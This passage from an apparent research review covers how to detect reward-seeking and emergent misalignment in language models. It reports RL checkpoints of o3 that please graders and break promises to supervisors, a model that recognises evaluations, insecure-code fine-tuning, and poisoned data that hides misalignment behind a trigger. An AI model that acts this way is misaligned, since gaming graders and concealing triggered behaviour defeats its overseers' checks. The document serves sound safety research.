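If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 points. If the documents only remind both copies that list comprehensions exist, both rates rise by about the same amount and the gap stays near zero. The researchers fine-tune the copies on the claims instead of putting them in a prompt, because a model may disbelieve claims in a prompt or treat them as a test.

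They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap tended to grow during the run. Gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they said that it rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The gap is more informative than either rate because both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than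 before.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy had its largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please. Another copy, which Redwood Research had trained to exploit its tests, had an average grader gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

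Reading a model's written reasoning takes less work but misses some cases. In tests that targeted reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. Activations may reveal some of the missed cases. The companion article cites Anthropic's finding that an activation monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes from Claude Opus 4.8, although a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

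The coding version of the method needs few judgements, because a program can count loops and list comprehensions. Each comparison still takes a lot of computation, because it requires two sets of documents, two fine-tuned copies of the model and about 300 answers from each copy. The method also doesn't predict how often the model will do harm, so a developer would need calibration runs to know whether a gap of 30 points is dangerous. The honesty test covered only two checkpoints.

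More capable models may also recognize the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. A model that follows the user because it expects the evaluator to reward this is still reward-seeking, but its grader gap would be small.

The growth in reward-seeking may not occur in every RL run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after RL with automatically checked answers and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo's RL stage changes the model little, as Sun and colleagues found for the values of the 7-billion-parameter version.

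### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

A theory of how RL changes behaviour might tell developers in advance which runs are likely to produce reward-seeking. In a simple idealized model, a trait appears in a share p of the answers. Answers with the trait earn an average reward of R₁ and the others R₀. A small training step changes the share by

ηp(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀),

where η is the size of the step. The trait spreads whenever answers that show it earn more, even if it did nothing to earn the reward. If a model happens to sound more arrogant when it solves a problem correctly, training can make it more arrogant. Rare traits spread slowly at first because p is small.

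Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more complete framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

*Physics of RL* analyses a toy model and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reasoning about reward can help in every environment while a trick may work in only one.

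In an invented example, a training run has 100 steps, and a strategy becomes twice as likely after every ten steps in which it earns a reward. At the start, a trick that works in only one kind of task is 100 times as likely as reasoning about what the grader will reward, which works in every kind.

- With two kinds of task, each trick gets 50 steps of practice and becomes 32 times as likely. Reasoning about the grader gets 100 steps and becomes 1,024 times as likely, but the trick is still about three times as common.
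- With ten kinds of task, each trick gets only ten steps and becomes twice as likely. Reasoning about the grader is now about five times as common as the trick.

In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. The variety needed is roughly a power law in the initial probability of that reasoning. For real models this is a hypothesis, and the toy model can't supply the constants.

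Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying their decomposition empirically across several RL pipelines. That supports it as an account of how traits change, but forecasting a change is harder than explaining one. Calculating R₁ − R₀ requires knowing which answers show the trait, so someone must name the trait and detect it in a sample. A rare trait may not appear in the sample at all.

The o3 experiment compared earlier and later checkpoints of a single run, so it doesn't test the hypothesis about variety. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same compute for each, and measure the grader gap in each copy. If the gap grew with the number of environments, developers could use the variety of a planned run as a warning before training starts, without labels for its answers. They would still need judged runs to decide how much variety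 should trigger the warning.

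## Do the reported successes survive harder tests?

Researchers have tested most alarms and forecasts for language models on emergent misalignment. Predicting this effect well is less useful if the effect is rare, or if its measured rate depends heavily on the choice of questions and judge. Recent studies have examined both problems.

### How common is emergent misalignment?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using two random seeds for all but one of the open models. They had the copies complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote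 that it would track the person down with a gun. A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10, and a run counted as misaligned only if the insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than the secure-code copy.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but more weakly. On the same eight questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 20% in the original experiment. After fine-tuning on secure code, the rate was 0.2%. Of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, three others with one seed, and seven with neither.

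Some models that passed may still have changed. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points lower after insecure code than after secure code, but its scores varied so much that the gap was not significant. A smaller gap of 1.02 points counted as misalignment for Qwen3-235B.

The results also depended heavily on the training data. All 12 models scored significantly worse after training on reckless medical advice. Some of this decline may reflect the trained behaviour itself, because many of the test sentences concern safety and harm.

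Fine-tuning changed larger models more, with a correlation between size and effect of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. The correlation for code depends on the few models above 200 billion parameters. Most tests of label-free signals used much smaller models. The seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues has been tried only on models up to 14 billion parameters, so its performance on the open models that insecure code affects most reliably is unknown.

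### Does early stopping solve the problem?

If a model learns its task before it becomes misaligned, a developer can stop training before the misalignment appears. Betley and colleagues doubted that this would be a simple remedy, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is more optimistic. For each of the seven code runs that ended misaligned, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure copies did not differ significantly. By then, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

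The right stopping point varied between runs. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer can't reuse the one from an earlier run. With the medical data, no model could both keep 90% of its task performance and avoid misalignment.

When to stop training also depends on which test is used. Thirteen code runs made models significantly less truthful, but only five of them were among the seven runs classified as misaligned on the sentence test. In two of the thirteen, truthfulness fell almost as soon as training began, before the model had learned much of the task.

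This form of early stopping needs labels, because it relies on judged answers from both an insecure and a secure run at every checkpoint. A monitor that detects the onset of misalignment could replace much of that judging. Developers who can't save checkpoints can lower the learning rate instead. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

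### Models with the same rate can behave differently

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends on how the answers are scored. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-off rules, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other about bodily waste. Judges found 5.9% and 4.5% of the answers misaligned, respectively.

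These figures are close to the 6% threshold that Nghiem and colleagues use to call a checkpoint dangerous, but their labels seem fairly robust. Besides the agreement between their two judges on whole runs, results from a separate set of 140 prompts covering seven traits matched the monitor's in 96.4% of cases. In studies without such checks, the results may reflect the judge's scoring as much as the model's behavior.

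The results also depend on which questions are asked. In the GPT-4o replication, the insecure copy's average alignment score was 32 points below the secure copy's on a question about what it would wish for, but only 2 points below on one from a user who had had enough of her husband.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested the resulting 104 models on up to 3,202 items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. If r is how often a behaviour occurred before fine-tuning and r′ how often it occurred afterwards, the shift is

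(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 50% to 60% is therefore a shift of 0.2, because it uses up a fifth of the room that was left.

The rate on the original eight questions predicted the average shift well, with a correlation of 0.84, but was poor at predicting which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates. In the median pair, the behaviour that differed most had shifts 0.28 apart, about four times the difference that resampling the test items would produce. That behaviour was most often deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions across the eight models, but it still shifted discrimination by 0.18.

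An alarm calibrated on the eight-question rate may predict that rate accurately and still miss a model that has become more deceptive. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on similarity between values by measuring the effect of training on each value separately.

### Realignment and the length of answers

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. Training on 40 safe examples then removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so the model seemed to have recovered quickly and permanently.

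But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. They conclude that the difference in length largely explained the rapid realignment. Length also affects activations, gradients and token probabilities, so a signal could separate two datasets by length alone.

The team also checked two signs that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. One is a spike in the size of the gradient. The other is a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights. If v_t is the vector of weights at step t, we can detect a turn from the cosine similarity between

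v_(t+5) − v_t and v_(t−5) − v_t.

The cosine similarity is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they double back. Both signals appeared at around step 200, but misaligned answers did not increase at the same time. In later rounds, the cosine similarity rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

These results come from one model and mainly one dataset. They are evidence against using gradient spikes or turns in the weights as alarms, but Rao and colleagues did not test trait directions or persona features.

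### The case that the effect is real

Matched controls are the best evidence that emergent misalignment is more than a measurement error. Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model for 12 of their 13 datasets, using the same prompts with aligned answers. These copies hardly changed on the eight behaviours, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the shifts in the first copies.

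Wang and colleagues produced the effect under quite different conditions, using reinforcement learning on reasoning models, where nobody supplies bad example answers. Rao and colleagues also reproduced it, and dispute only how robust it is.

The average shift across behaviours varied widely between models, from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It had no clear relation to model size across the range tested, 4 to 70 billion parameters. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least, which is encouraging. But LoRA training may not have reached enough of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, and Gemma still had a shift of 0.425 in deception. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so we don't know how much these figures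 would vary with another seed.

### Rare failures and false alarms

An alarm's error rates do not tell a developer how many of its warnings will be correct, because that also depends on how common failures are. If a share π of checkpoints is dangerous, the false negative rate is m and the false positive rate is f, then the share of correct alarms is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

In a test on 468 checkpoints, of which 217 (46%) were dangerous, the seven-trait monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (m) and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (f). Of its 218 alarms, 213 (98%) were correct.

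Now suppose a developer monitors 10,000 checkpoints, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitor flags 98 of the dangerous checkpoints and 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 198 false alarms. Only 98 of the 296 alarms (33%) are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the number of dangerous checkpoints.

| Dangerous checkpoints | Correct alarms per 10,000 checkpoints | False alarms per 10,000 checkpoints | Share of alarms that are correct |
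|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 4,517 | 108 | 98% |
| 10% | 982 | 180 | 85% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

Such an alarm can still be useful. In the 1% case, the developer has to judge 296 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and misses only two dangerous ones. But stopping or discarding a training run because of a single alarm would be a mistake.

In the 1% case, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11% for nine in ten alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is that low, a developer would need to test it on about 2,700 independent safe checkpoints without one false alarm.

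### Few runs behind many checkpoints

Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, because a model changes little in ten training steps. The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 runs, 12 of which stayed safe. Nghiem and colleagues account for this by resampling whole runs to compute confidence intervals. The linear regression version of their monitor had a false negative rate of 16.6%, with an interval from 5.8% to 29.6%. Treating the 217 dangerous checkpoints as independent would wrongly narrow that interval to about 12% to 22%.

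The interval for the best version's false positive rate is 0.4% to 4.4%, so if 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, between 18% and 71% of that version's alarms could be correct.

A developer may care more about whole runs than about checkpoints. None of the 12 safe runs set off the alarm, but even if the true false-alarm rate were 22%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 12 runs. All 12 also used the same dataset of number sequences, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of harmless training. The experiment with careful and reckless answers about extreme sports helps by adding 12 harmless runs on a second dataset.

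### Choices made along the way

Researchers can make a signal look better by trying many versions and reporting the best. Suppose they compute a useless signal at 20 layers of a model and compare each layer's values with the outcomes of ten training runs. At any one layer, chance alone will typically produce a Spearman correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative. If the layers were independent, the highest of the 20 correlations would average about 0.6. Real layers resemble each other, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

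Nghiem and colleagues avoided most of this problem. They chose the layer by how strongly steering there changed the model's answers, and used calibration data to set the 6% threshold. But their results depend on the type of regression. With boosted trees, only about 8% of alarms would be correct if 1% of checkpoints were dangerous. Other forecasts depend more on choices made after seeing the results, such as the steering strength in *From Data to Behavior*.

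A signal can also succeed by tracking a factor that affects many outcomes, as the tendency to refuse probably did in the study of Olmo's values. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment after training on insecure code (the correlation between initial alignment and the change was −0.60). But initial alignment did not predict the difference between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code (−0.15, which is compatible with chance). It seems to indicate how easily any fine-tuning disturbs a model, rather than how harmful a particular dataset is.

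Gupta and colleagues show that detectors based on activations can also respond to superficial features. They tested two published deception probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on honest text. The probes often flagged sarcasm, games in which the user asks for wrong answers only, and translations of a deceptive sentence. Trait directions could have the same weakness, since they also come from contrasting examples. The seven-trait monitor uses the same neutral prompts at every checkpoint, so a change of topic can't trigger it, but a harmless change in the model's tone might.

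### Would a few judged answers work as well?

Nghiem and colleagues compared their monitor with alarms based on training loss, weights and activations, but a developer could also judge a small sample of answers at each checkpoint. Suppose the developer judges 30 answers and flags the checkpoint if at least two are misaligned. If we ignore judging errors, this rule has the following chances of raising an alarm:

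| Model's true rate of misaligned answers | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 8% | 70% |
| 20% | 99% |

The rule works well for clearly safe and clearly dangerous models but badly near the 6% threshold. In the sports test, all of the monitor's misses were also close to the threshold.

Once calibrated, the monitor needs no judged answers, but calibrating it took about 45,000. That many judgments would cover 30 answers at each of 1,500 checkpoints, or about 115 training runs with 13 checkpoints each. A developer who plans fewer runs with the same set-up would probably do better to judge answers directly. Direct judging also avoids the 48 calibration runs and works on new models and on models that are already misaligned, where the monitor can fail completely.

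The comparison changes when a model fails only rarely. If it misbehaves in one answer out of 10,000, a developer has to judge about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior. A signal that revealed the underlying tendency would save a great deal of work. But so far, researchers have calibrated and tested the monitor only on misalignment that shows up within a few dozen answers.

### Failures that stay hidden

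Both judged samples and activation monitors depend on the prompts a developer chooses. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the prompt contains a particular trigger, so it may pass both. Nghiem and colleagues leave deliberately hidden backdoors and models that detect evaluations to future work.

Ordinary safety measures can accidentally produce a similar problem. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which mixing in harmless data or fine-tuning further on good answers removed emergent misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. Early stopping may have the same weakness. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested early-stopped models with adversarial prompts. The early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, although the early-stopped copy of DeepSeek-V3.1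 did no worse than its secure counterpart.

Inspecting the training data does not rule out hidden failures either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that data that passed safety screening still made models misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples that do little by themselves can create hidden misalignment when clean data is added to form a larger, mostly clean dataset. In one of their experiments, misaligned answers rose from about 7% to 16% on prompts with the trigger and stayed near the original model's level on ordinary prompts. They worked with small models and did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger ones.

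Forecasts that average over a dataset have a serious problem, because adding clean data lowers the predicted effect while the real effect may grow. Any method that scores training examples one at a time also has a problem, because an example's effect depends on the rest of the dataset.

### Which signals are in doubt?

The evidence against the signals is uneven. Some have failed a direct test, while others have not yet faced the relevant one.

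| Signal | Reason for doubt | Test still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient spikes and turns in the LoRA weights | They did not track misalignment in repeated training rounds | More models and datasets |
| Averages over the training data | Clean data lowers the average but can strengthen the effect | Forecasts for mixed datasets with a hidden trigger |
| Seven-trait monitor | Most alarms would be false if dangerous checkpoints were rare | Many varied harmless runs, and misbehaviour that needs a trigger |
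| Toxic persona feature | It barely rose in some models that gave misaligned answers | Error rates on new fine-tuning runs |
| Self-ratings | They improved more than behaviour after realignment | Models with a reason to hide their misalignment |
| Similarity between values | Shared factors such as answer length may explain part of the correlation | Ordinary training data that teaches many values at once |
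| Confidence and agreement | Models can make the same mistake confidently | Any test on the alignment of free-form replies |

Clarke and colleagues' finding may be less of a problem for Bhalla and colleagues' method, which compares each group of preference pairs with the rest of the dataset and so looks for the kind of contrast that an overall average hides. Bhalla and colleagues have not tested it on poisoned data, and it would still miss a trigger that no feature in their autoencoder represents.
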